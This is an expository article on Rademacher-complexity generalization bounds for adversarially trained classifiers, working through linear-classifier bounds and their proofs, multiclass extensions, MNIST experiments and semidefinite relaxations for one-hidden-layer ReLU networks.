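# Rademacher-complexity generalization bounds for adversarial training of neural networks

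## What is a generalization bound for adversarial training meant to guarantee?

Adversarial training fits a classifier, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the answer. The need for it became clear in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues noticed that a perturbation too small for a person to see could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A network that classifies altered versions of its training images correctly may still fail on altered versions of new images. Since 2018, researchers in learning theory have tried to prove upper limits on this difference in performance, called generalization bounds. Many of these bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random noise.

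### The min-max objective

Let the training set hold n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each input xᵢ is a list of d numbers (for an image, its pixel values) and yᵢ is the correct label. An attacker may replace xᵢ with any x′ᵢ at distance at most ε. The distance is usually a p-norm, and the commonest choice is p = ∞, under which no single coordinate may move by more than ε. The adversarial loss on an example is the largest loss that the attacker can cause in this way. Adversarial training looks for the classifier f, within some class F, that makes the average of these worst losses as small as possible:

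min over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ)

For a deep network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Practitioners approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and pulls the result back into the permitted ball if it has left it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the usual settings for small images, with ten steps of 2/255 and ε = 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

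The robust risk R̃(f) is the expected adversarial loss on a new example from the data distribution, and the robust training error R̃ₙ(f) is the average adversarial loss on the n training examples. The robust generalization gap is R̃(f) − R̃ₙ(f).

A bound on the robust gap is useful only for a classifier whose robust training error is already low, because a classifier can have a small gap and still perform badly under attack. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG-19 image network without attacks and then attacked it. It failed on 100% of both the training and test images, so its robust gap was exactly zero.

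### How large is the gap?

The early figures came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites as motivation a deep network that, after PGD training, reached about 96% robust accuracy on the training images but 47% on the test images.

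Those figures are out of date. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this problem, correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked test images and 93.6% of clean ones, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Much of the improvement came from extra data. Huang and colleagues list about 55% for adversarial training without generated images and 72% for their best recipe with 50 million images from a diffusion model, though the two runs also use different architectures. With 300 million generated images, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74%, which the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still lists as the state of the art despite the higher leaderboard result. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that level off near 90%. They estimate that human accuracy also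 levels off there, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Probably no classifier, then, can eliminate all of the measured robust risk.

These figures do not show the gap between training and test accuracy, because RobustBench records accuracy only on test images. The nearest substitute is *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026), which compares eight recent methods on CIFAR-10 using one architecture and a single protocol. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was between 2.86 and 10.36 points lower on test images than on training images. The test accuracies under this attack ranged from 56% to 62%, well below those of the leaderboard's top models. When 50,000 generated images were added, robust test accuracy rose for all eight methods, but the gap widened for two of them.

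Very large gaps between robust training and test error still occur. Xiao and colleagues also trained their VGG-19 adversarially, without extra data, and found a robust training error of 0.02% and a robust test error of 58.92%. Long training widens the gap. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images peaks partway through training and then declines while the robust training error keeps falling. The effect is mild at ε = 2/255 and more severe at larger radii.

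The eight methods that Luo and colleagues compared share an architecture, a training set and a radius, but their gaps differ more than threefold. A bound that depends only on those three things has to cover the method with the largest gap, so it cannot explain why another does better. To explain the difference, a bound must also depend on the learned weights. The Rademacher bounds use the size of the weights, usually relative to the margin by which the classifier gets its answers right.

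### Rademacher complexity and the uniform bound

If we fix a classifier before seeing any data, its average loss on n independent examples will be close to its true risk, by the law of large numbers. This argument fails for a trained classifier, because the learner picks f after looking at the sample and favours a function that happens to do well on it. A guarantee for the chosen function therefore has to hold for every function the learner might have chosen, which is harder when the class of those functions is richer.

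Write H for the class of loss functions g(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y), one for each f in F. Toss a fair coin for every training example, and let σᵢ be +1 or −1 accordingly. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H is

Rad(H) = average over σ of [ the largest value, over g in H, of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Suppose a class contains two classifiers and the sample has two examples. The first classifier errs only on the first example, and the second errs only on the second. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the classifiers' losses on the sample are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1).

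| Signs (σ₁, σ₂) | Sum for g₁ | Sum for g₂ | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column averages 1/2, and dividing by n = 2 gives a complexity of 1/4. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce all four patterns of right and wrong on the two examples has complexity 1/2, the maximum for losses between 0 and 1.

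The theorem that connects this number to risk goes back to Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson in 2002. In the form that Xiao and colleagues use, it applies to any loss with values in [0, C]. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 Rad(H) + 3C √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where R and Rₙ are the ordinary risk and training error, with no attacker. The last term is small for realistic samples: with C = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 it comes to about 0.018. Nearly everything hangs on the middle term. If the class can produce every pattern of errors on the sample, 2 Rad(H) equals 1 and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it exceeds the greatest value the loss can take and rules nothing out (a common fate for deep networks once someone inserts the actual weights).

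The bound can cover infinitely many functions at once because the proof works with a single random number, the largest value of R(f) − Rₙ(f) over the whole class. Swapping one training example for another changes that number by at most C/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality it rarely exceeds its mean by more than C√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). To bound the mean, the proof replaces the true risk with the average loss on a second sample of the same size. Corresponding examples in the two samples are interchangeable, so multiplying each difference of losses by a random sign doesn't change the distribution. Separating the two samples again bounds the mean by twice the expected Rademacher complexity. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces that expectation with the complexity of the actual sample. Because the complexity is multiplied by 2, this step adds twice the first error term, which gives the final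 bound its factor of 3.

Yin and colleagues note that, up to constant factors, Rademacher complexity is also a lower bound on the largest generalization gap in the class. It is therefore a fair measure of the worst function's gap, but may be a poor one for the function that training returns, which can generalize much better.

### From ordinary losses to adversarial ones

The proof uses two facts about the loss, that its values lie in [0, C] and that its values on different examples are independent once f is fixed. Both survive the attack. A maximum of numbers in [0, C] lies in [0, C], and for a given f the worst perturbation of an example depends on that example alone. The training examples are still clean, independent draws, and the attacker comes in only through the definition of the loss. So one may put the class H̃ of adversarial losses in place of H and change nothing else:

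R̃(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f) + 2 Rad(H̃) + 3C √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

Rad(H̃) is the adversarial Rademacher complexity, or ARC. In tiny classes, a stronger attacker can raise or lower it. Suppose two classifiers are both right on two clean examples, so their ordinary losses are all zero and their ordinary complexity is 0. If the attacker can fool the first classifier only on the first example and the second only on the second, the adversarial losses are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the ARC is 1/4, as in the table. If the attacker can fool both classifiers on both examples, the two loss functions coincide and the ARC falls back to 0, which is as worthless here as the zero for the VGG-19 trained without attacks.

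Two groups independently introduced this way of studying robust generalization in October 2018, and each paper describes the other as concurrent. Yin and colleagues obtained a result for networks with one hidden layer. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (revised January 2019), used a different method, function transformations, to reach deeper networks.

The guarantee covers every perturbation in the ball, including those from attacks that nobody has yet devised. But the training error on the right-hand side is also an exact maximum, and PGD gives only a lower estimate of it. The shortfall can be considerable. When Luo and colleagues compared their eight methods without generated images, the most robust of the eight networks had a test accuracy of 61.87% under ten-step PGD and 54.56% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. The theorem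 therefore no longer guarantees a bound on the worst case if the training error in the inequality is measured with PGD. The theorem also assumes that the training examples come from the distribution of interest. Training on 300 million images from a diffusion model makes n enormous, but the bound then applies to the images that the model generates rather than to real photographs.

### Margins and the contraction inequality

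What remains is to estimate Rad(H̃), and a handful of tools recur in every attempt. The first step is usually to strip away the loss function. With two classes, labels y = ±1 and a real-valued score f(x), the margin is y f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right. Suppose the loss is φ(y f(x)) for some non-increasing function φ. The attacker then raises the loss by lowering the margin:

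max over x′ of φ(y f(x′)) = φ( min over x′ of y f(x′) )

A function φ is K-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than K times the change in its argument. By the contraction inequality, also called Talagrand's lemma, applying such a φ to every function in a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most K. Hence Rad(H̃) ≤ K · Rad(F̃), where F̃ is the class of worst-case margins. Authors often use the name ARC for Rad(F̃) also.

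The plain error count is no use as φ, because it jumps from 1 to 0 at margin zero and no finite K will do. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope. It equals 1 for margins at or below zero, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at a margin of γ, so K = 1/γ. Since it is never smaller than the error count, and never larger than a count of margins at or below γ, the bound becomes a statement about errors. For any γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in the class,

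P(the attacker can make f err) ≤ (share of training examples whose margin the attacker can push to γ or below) + (2/γ) Rad(F̃) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

Raising the margin threshold γ shrinks the complexity term but can make more training examples count against the classifier. With more than two classes, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any decision, so the size of the weights means little unless it is divided by the margin.

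### Dual norms

An attacker who perturbs x by at most ε in p-norm can change a linear score w·x by at most ε‖w‖_q, where q is the dual exponent, given by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some perturbation achieves this limit. For example, if w = (3, −4), ε = 0.1 and p = ∞, the attacker can shift each coordinate by 0.1 in the damaging direction, which changes the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, or ε times the 1-norm of w. If p = 2 instead, q is also 2, and the largest possible change is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The worst-case margin of a linear classifier, a minimum over perturbed inputs x′, therefore has the closed form y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q. Khim and Loh prove this in slightly more general form.

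### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

Where no such formula exists, one can count functions instead. The covering number N(ζ) of a class is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within ζ of at least one of them, with distance measured as the root-mean-square difference on the sample. Xiao and colleagues give the one-dimensional example f(x) = wx, with |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B. Two weights that differ by at most ζ/B give functions that differ by at most ζ, so a grid of about MB/ζ weights is enough. For M = B = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the ten weights −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9 are enough.

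Counting helps because finite classes are easy. By a lemma of Pascal Massart, N functions whose root-mean-square value on the sample is at most r have Rademacher complexity at most r√(2 log N / n). For the toy class in the table, r = √(1/2) and N = 2, which gives 0.59 where the true value is 0.25. For an infinite class one could apply the lemma to a cover and add ζ for the error of approximation. Dudley's integral does better by using a whole series of covers, from coarse to fine, and summing the small corrections between one and the next. If the class contains the zero function and r is again the largest root-mean-square value, then

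Rad(H) ≤ min over α ≥ 0 of [ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ from α to r of √(log N(ζ)) dζ ]

The integral depends on the covering number only through its logarithm, so a class can need a very large number of functions to cover it and still have moderate complexity. For the one-dimensional example, the integral gives MB/√n times a constant somewhat above 10, while a direct calculation gives MB/√n. The integral therefore has the right dependence on n, M and B but a loose constant.

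Bounds for ordinary deep networks apply these tools one layer at a time. One method peels off the last weight matrix and expresses the complexity of a network with L matrices in terms of that of a network with L − 1. The other covers the layers in turn and adds the logarithms of the covering numbers. Xiao and colleagues explain that both methods treat the features entering each layer as a fixed set, which the earlier layers computed from fixed training inputs. Under attack, the features are no longer fixed, because the attacker chooses the inputs after seeing the whole network.

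## How much does an attacker add to the complexity of a linear classifier?

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best perturbation has a simple formula. We can use it to determine the adversarial Rademacher complexity (ARC) to within a small constant factor and see where the extra complexity comes from.

The attacker may move an input by at most ε in the r-norm, and r* is the dual exponent of r. The learner may use any weight vector w with p-norm at most W, and q is the dual exponent of p. This section uses p for the norm on the weights, whereas the previous section used it for the attacker's norm. In most of what follows, r = ∞ and r* = 1.

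### The worst-case margin

For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual-norm formula of the previous section gives the worst-case margin as

min over ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε of y(w·x′) = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

For an attack in another norm, ‖w‖_{r*} takes the place of ‖w‖₁.

Khim and Loh put the worst case into a form that makes sense for any two-class classifier. Their supremum transform replaces the score f(x) by the worst score within the attacker's reach, which is the lowest one if y = +1 and the highest if y = −1:

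Ψf(x, y) = −y · max over ‖δ‖_r ≤ ε of (−y) f(x + δ)

If the loss never rises as the margin grows, the adversarial loss of f equals the ordinary loss of Ψf, so the standard theory applies to Ψf. For a linear classifier with an offset b, Ψf is w·x + b − yε‖w‖_{r*}.

Without the condition on the loss, an attacker could increase the loss by pushing the prediction either up or down. This happens with squared error in regression, where a prediction can be too high or too low. Khim and Loh handle this by computing the highest and lowest predictions in the ball and taking the larger loss. The result is still exact, but the extra case increases the complexity by a factor of 2.

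The formula also settles a difficulty that networks leave open. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), adversarial training of a linear classifier amounts to minimising

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖_{r*})

This is a convex problem, so a standard solver finds the global minimum. We can then compute the robust training error in the generalization bound exactly, whereas for a deep network PGD only estimates it from below. The objective looks like that of a support vector machine, which penalises large weights, but here only examples whose margin after the attack is below 1 contribute to the penalty.

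### Upper and lower bounds

Let F̃ again be the class of worst-case margins. Khim and Loh assume that every input has 2-norm at most B and that every weight vector satisfies ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂ and ‖w‖_{r*} ≤ M_*. Their lemma is

Rad(F̃) ≤ M₂B/√n + εM_*/(2√n)

The first term is the usual bound for linear classifiers without an attacker, and the second is the attacker's contribution. (Their proof drops the offset b. If |b| ≤ β, restoring it adds at most β/√n.)

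Yin and colleagues treat the ℓ∞ attack, without an offset, and bound the complexity from below as well. For the class F of linear functions with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, their theorem states that

max( Rad(F), cεW d^(1/q)/√n ) ≤ Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εW d^(1/q)/√n

where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on nothing in the problem. The ordinary complexity Rad(F) is W/n times the average of ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖_q over the random signs.

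The left-hand inequality shows that an attack never lowers the complexity over a full ball of weight vectors. In the toy classes of the previous section, by contrast, a stronger attacker could bring the complexity back down to zero. The right-hand inequality limits the increase, which shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as the ordinary term.

Khim and Loh conclude that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization error, while Yin and colleagues stress a dependence on dimension that the learner cannot avoid unless p = 1. But the two papers' upper bounds agree up to a factor of 2. If ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, the 1-norm of w can be as large as W d^(1/q), which happens when all the entries have the same size. Khim and Loh's constant M_* therefore contains the factor d^(1/q) whenever the learner controls the p-norm of w, although they don't write it out.

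### Proof

Fix the random signs and write u = Σσᵢyᵢxᵢ, a vector with d coordinates, and v = εΣσᵢ, a single number. The complexity asks how well the best weight vector can match the signs, that is, for the maximum of

Σᵢ σᵢ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ ) = w·u − v‖w‖₁

Coordinate j contributes wⱼuⱼ − v|wⱼ|. This is largest when wⱼ has the sign of uⱼ, and it then equals |wⱼ|(|uⱼ| − v). If v is greater than |uⱼ|, any nonzero weight makes the contribution negative, so the best choice is wⱼ = 0. Only the coordinates with |uⱼ| > v count, and by the definition of the dual norm the maximum is

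W ‖(|u| − v)₊‖_q

where (|u| − v)₊ is the vector with coordinates max(|uⱼ| − v, 0).

Now pair every sign vector with its negative. Flipping all the signs turns u into −u and v into −v but leaves |u| alone, and the two sign vectors are equally likely. So n·Rad(F̃) is the average over σ of

(W/2) [ ‖(|u| − |v|)₊‖_q + ‖ |u| + |v| ‖_q ]

in which |u| + |v| means that the number |v| is added to each coordinate of |u|.

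**Upper bound.** The first norm in the bracket is at most ‖u‖_q. The second is at most ‖u‖_q + |v|d^(1/q), because a vector with d coordinates equal to |v| has q-norm |v|d^(1/q). Together they come to at most 2‖u‖_q + |v|d^(1/q). The average of W‖u‖_q/n is the ordinary complexity, since the labels only flip signs that are random anyway. The sum of n random signs has variance n, so the average of |Σσᵢ| is at most √n. Hence

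Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εW d^(1/q)/(2√n)

**Lower bound.** In each coordinate, (|uⱼ| − |v|)₊ + |uⱼ| + |v| is at least 2|uⱼ|. By the triangle inequality the two norms then add up to at least 2‖u‖_q, which gives Rad(F̃) ≥ Rad(F). The second norm alone is also at least |v|d^(1/q), and by Khintchine's inequality the average of |Σσᵢ| is at least √(n/2). So

Rad(F̃) ≥ εW d^(1/q)/(2√2·√n)

The constant c can therefore be 1/(2√2), about 0.35, and the upper bound is at most 1 + √2, about 2.4, times the lower bound. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves the bounds with these constants, for attacks in any norm, using the same pairing of signs.

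The preprint of Yin and colleagues takes a slightly different route and contains a slip. Its equation (10) has ‖u − v sgn(u)‖_q where the calculation above has ‖(|u| − v)₊‖_q. The two agree as long as v is no greater than any |uⱼ|. Where v is greater, the preprint's formula gives coordinate j the value v − |uⱼ|, but the learner can get at most zero from that coordinate. A simple example has n = d = W = x = y = 1 and ε = 2. For σ = +1, the learner maximises w − 2|w| over |w| ≤ 1 and gets 0. For σ = −1, the learner maximises −w + 2|w| and gets 3. The true complexity is the average of these, 1.5, but the preprint's formula gives 1 and 3, which average to 2.

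The theorem still holds, because an overestimate keeps the upper bound valid and the pairing argument proves the lower bound with a smaller c, whose value the theorem does not specify.

### Where the dimension comes from

An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in d dimensions is a cube with sides of length 2ε. Each corner differs from the centre by ε in every coordinate, so its Euclidean distance from the centre is ε√d. For a 28 × 28 image (d = 784) and ε = 0.1, that distance is 2.8, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

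Suppose the learner limits the 2-norm of the weights to W. A weight vector whose entries all have size W/√d points towards a corner of the cube, and the attacker can change its score by εW√d. A vector with a single nonzero entry of size W has the same 2-norm, but the attacker can change its score by only εW. The lower bound on complexity is large because the class contains the spread-out vectors. If the learner limits the p-norm instead, the largest possible change in score is W times the q-norm of the corner, which is εd^(1/q) in general and ε when p = 1.

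The attacker's term stays fairly small because the attack subtracts the same number, ε‖w‖₁, from the margin of every example. When the margins are correlated with the random signs, this number acts as a single adjustable constant between −εW d^(1/q) and 0. The best choice is the most negative constant when the signs have a negative sum and 0 when they have a positive sum. Only half of the sign patterns therefore contribute, which produces the 2 in the denominator. The range of the constant grows with d, but a single constant is easy to estimate from n examples.

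With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and W = 1, the added term εW d^(1/q)/(2√n) takes these values:

| Norm that limits the weights | d = 196 | d = 784 | d = 3,136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| p = 2 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| p = ∞ | 0.31 | 1.24 | 4.96 |

The increase depends on both the norm that bounds the attack and the norm that bounds the weights. Awasthi and colleagues show that for an attack bounded in the r-norm and weights bounded in the p-norm, the factor is the larger of 1 and d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), where d is the input dimension. With an ℓ2 attack and weights bounded in the 2-norm, there is no dimension factor. For an ℓ∞ attack, the factor √d reappears in Yin and colleagues' lower bound for neural networks.

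W = 1 is a different constraint in each row of the table, so the small added term in the first row does not show that an ℓ1 limit has no drawback. A vector with 784 equal entries and 2-norm 1 has 1-norm 28. To allow this vector under an ℓ1 limit, the learner must set W = 28, which brings the added term back to 0.044. Limiting the 1-norm helps if some classifier with a few large weights separates the classes by a good margin. If the evidence is spread thinly over many pixels, the limit reduces the margins, which loosens the bound because it depends on W divided by the margin.

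The effect of dimension also depends on what we hold fixed as d grows. For p = 2, the ordinary complexity is at most WB/√n, which doesn't depend explicitly on d. But if the images gain pixels of the same typical brightness s, their norm B is about s√d, so the ordinary bound grows like √d, as the attacker's term does. The ratio of the attacker's term to the ordinary bound is then ε/(2s) in every dimension. With ε = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the attack adds about a sixth to the ordinary bound. The attacker's share grows with dimension only if the norm of the inputs grows more slowly than √d.

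### More than two classes

With K classes, the classifier has a weight vector w_k for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The correct class y has to beat every rival k, and each of these contests is a two-class problem with weights w_y − w_k. The exact worst-case margin is therefore

min over k ≠ y of [ (w_y − w_k)·x − ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁ ]

Yin and colleagues start from this formula and assume that each w_k has p-norm at most W. The steps of their proof give a complexity term, for the ramp loss with margin γ, of

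(4KW/γ) [ ε√K d^(1/q)/√n + (1/n) Σ_y (average over σ of ‖Σ over examples of class y of σᵢxᵢ‖_q) ]

(The theorem as printed has 2 in front instead of 4. It seems to have lost the factor of 2 that multiplies Rademacher complexity in the uniform bound.)

The factor K outside the bracket appears because the loss is a maximum over K functions, and the complexity of a maximum is at most the sum of their complexities. The √K inside comes from treating the training examples of each class separately. A class with n_y examples contributes √n_y, and these square roots can add up to as much as √(Kn). For p = 2, the other part of the bracket can also be as large as B√(K/n), so the whole term grows like K^(3/2).

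Without an attacker, the bound that Yin and colleagues quote for comparison grows only like K. Setting ε = 0 in the robust bound does not remove its additional factor of √K, so that factor comes from the method of proof rather than from the attacker.

Khim and Loh obtain linear growth in K by relaxing the loss. They apply the supremum transform to each class's score separately, which lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w_y‖_{r*} and raises each rival's score by ε‖w_k‖_{r*}. A real attacker has to use one perturbation for all the scores, so the transformed loss is only an upper bound on the adversarial loss. (Their corollary prints an equals sign at this point, where only "at most" holds.) Take w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (1, −1) and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1. The difference of the two vectors is (0, 2), so the attacker can lower the margin by 0.2, but the separate transforms lower it by 0.4.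 With M₂ and M_* now limiting the norms of each class's weights, the complexity term is

(8K/γ) · M₂B/√n + (4K/γ) · εM_*/√n

The saving in K is paid for in the training error, which one must now compute with the harsher loss.

Neither bound is small at realistic sizes. For ten classes, 784 pixels, 1,000 training images, ε = 0.1 and weight vectors of 2-norm at most 1, the attacker alone adds 3.5/γ to Khim and Loh's bound and 11.2/γ to Yin and colleagues' bound. The bounds are therefore vacuous unless the training margins are well above 3.5 and 11.2, respectively.

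### Experiments on handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues tested the linear theory on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They adversarially trained ten-class linear classifiers using the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each run used only 1,000 training images to make the gap easy to see. They repeated each combination of ε and λ ten times with a new random sample.

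The robust generalization gap shrank as λ increased, as the theory suggests. But the paper plots only the gap for these runs, which doesn't show that the penalty improved robust accuracy on new images. A penalty strong enough to set every weight to zero would also remove the gap, while making the classifier useless. The paper also reports no comparison with an ℓ2 penalty, so it is unclear whether choosing the 1-norm mattered.

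In a further experiment they removed the penalty and varied the number of pixels, d. To shrink the images to d = 196, they replaced each 2 × 2 block of pixels with one pixel whose value was the square root of the sum of the four squared values. To enlarge them to d = 3,136, they replaced each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 block of pixels of value a/2. Both operations preserve the 2-norm of every image. At equal ε, the gap increased with d.

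This agrees with the factor √d, but the enlarged images contain no new information. Suppose a classifier gives a pixel of value a the weight w. On the enlarged image, where each of the pixel's four copies has value a/2, it can give each copy the weight w/2, and the score is unchanged because 4 × (w/2) × (a/2) = wa. An attacker who moves each copy by up to ε can now change the score by 4 × (w/2) × ε = 2εw, twice as much as before. Giving the copies unequal weights doesn't help the learner, because averaging the weights within each block doesn't change the clean scores and never makes the attack more effective. So for a linear classifier, enlarging the images fourfold is the same as doubling ε on the original ones, which is why the gap is larger at 3,136 pixels. The experiment supports the claim that ε√d is what matters when the norm of the images is fixed, but it doesn't show that higher-resolution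 photographs are harder to classify robustly.

The same construction shows the limits of the ℓ1 remedy. Four weights of w/2 have the same 2-norm as one weight of w but twice its 1-norm. If the learner keeps the 1-norm at 1 as the images grow, the added complexity stays at 0.0016, but this halves every score the classifier can produce on these images.

### Complexity and the error of a trained classifier

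The lower bound of Yin and colleagues applies to the whole class, not to the particular classifier that training returns. For instance, the weight vector w = 0 belongs to every class considered here and has a gap of zero in every dimension. The lower bound also concerns the complexity of the margins, whereas the guarantee depends on the complexity of the losses. The contraction inequality only bounds the complexity of the losses from above in terms of that of the margins, so the losses may be much less complex.

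For a linear classifier, the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin, on training examples and new examples alike. The subtraction cancels in the gap between the average worst-case margin on new data and the average on the training set, so this gap is the same as without an attacker. Yet the attacker's term in the Rademacher complexity comes entirely from that subtraction. An adjustable constant increases Rademacher complexity even though a constant cannot overfit. The complexity of a class matches its largest gap only up to a correction of order 1/√n times the size of the functions, and the attacker's term has exactly that form.

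One can use this to prove a guarantee in which the attacker's √d disappears. For a fixed number t, subtracting t from every margin does not affect the contraction inequality, so the ramp losses of y(w·x) − t have complexity at most Rad(F)/γ. The actual shift ε‖w‖₁ varies with w, but it always lies between 0 and T = εW d^(1/q). Choose N = 10T/γ values of t (rounded up), spaced γ/10 apart, apply the uniform bound to each with δ/N in place of δ, and round each classifier's own shift up to the next value. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the class then satisfies

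P(the attacker can make w err) ≤ (share of training examples with worst-case margin at most 1.1γ) + (2/γ) Rad(F) + 3√(log(2N/δ) / 2n)

The complexity part now depends on the attack radius and the factor d^(1/q) only through the logarithm of N. With the values from the table, p = 2, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound based on ARC adds 0.044, 0.089 and 0.177 to the ordinary guarantee for d = 196, 784 and 3,136. The bound with the grid of shifts adds 0.040, 0.049 and 0.057, but it requires a margin threshold 10% higher.

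An earlier result supports the same conclusion. As Yin and colleagues note, Daniel Cullina and colleagues had shown in 2018 that an attack does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The unavoidable dimension factor is thus a feature of ARC and need not hurt the robust generalization of linear classifiers. The attack harms a linear classifier mostly by raising its robust training error, because every training example must still have a positive margin after ε‖w‖₁ is subtracted.

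## Why did the first neural-network bound stop at one hidden ReLU layer?

For a linear classifier, an ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin of every example by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁. With even one hidden layer, the reduction depends on the input, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Yin and colleagues therefore used an upper bound on the adversarial loss from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which bounds the damage any attack can do with a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem over matrices. That program works only for networks with one hidden layer, so the generalization bound does too.

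### The worst perturbation of a network

A network with one hidden layer of h units computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ρ(wⱼ·x)

where wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, vⱼ is its output weight, and ρ(t) = max(t, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is active when wⱼ·x is positive and otherwise contributes nothing.

The attacker's problem is non-concave, so a method that only moves uphill may stop at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units, input weights 1 and −1, and output weights 1 computes f(x) = |x|. An attacker who wants to raise f from x = 0.02 with ε = 0.1 can reach any point between −0.08 and 0.12. The highest value is 0.12, at the right end, but the left end is also a local maximum, with a value of 0.08. A PGD attack that starts to the left of zero moves to the left end and stays there.

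With one input, the attacker can easily check both ends. With d inputs and many pairs of units that compute |wⱼ·x|, the highest value lies at one of the cube's 2^d corners, or about 10^236 corners for a 784-pixel image. Against a linear classifier, the attacker can choose the direction for each pixel separately, but here the best direction for one pixel depends on the choices for all the others. No known algorithm finds the best corner efficiently for arbitrary weights. If the output weights have both signs, the best point may not be a corner.

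The proof for linear classifiers does not extend to networks for the same reason. It collected the inputs into one vector u and the attack into one number v, which was possible because the attack reduced every example's margin by the same amount. In a network, the reduction depends on which units are active near xᵢ. Each example has its own worst perturbation, which changes with the weights, so there is no simple expression to maximise over the weights.

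### From the gradient to a quadratic problem

Raghunathan and colleagues start with two classes. Here f(x) is now the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so vⱼ is the difference between two output weights, and the attack succeeds if f(x′) > 0.

Move from x to x′ in a straight line. The total change in f is the integral of its slope along the way. By the dual-norm argument, the slope along an allowed perturbation is never more than ε times the 1-norm of the gradient, so

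f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max over x̃ in the ball of ‖∇f(x̃)‖₁

The maximum has to run over the whole ball because a network can be almost flat at x and steep a short distance away. Defences that flatten the network only at the training points have failed for this reason.

For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is Σⱼ sⱼvⱼwⱼ, where sⱼ is 1 if unit j is active and 0 if it isn't. Which patterns of active units occur inside the ball is a hard question, so the method ignores it and permits every vector s with entries between 0 and 1. The 1-norm of a vector z is the largest value of t·z over vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. The bound on the change in f becomes

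ε · max over s and t of Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ(wⱼ·t)

Here t is the direction of the attack and s indicates which units are active. For a given direction, the maximum includes the full contribution of each unit that helps the attack and excludes each unit that hinders it. The expression no longer depends on the input x.

This can greatly overestimate how much an attack can change the output. Suppose a network has two hidden units with identical input weights but output weights of +1 and −1. The units cancel, so the output is always zero and no attack can change it. But the maximum occurs with the first unit on and the second off, a pattern that no input produces, and equals ε times the 1-norm of the shared weight vector.

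### From the quadratic problem to the semidefinite program

The new objective is still not concave, because it contains products of pairs of variables, an sⱼ times an entry of t. Raghunathan and colleagues compare it to MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed in 1995 that a semidefinite program approximates it well, and the same method works here.

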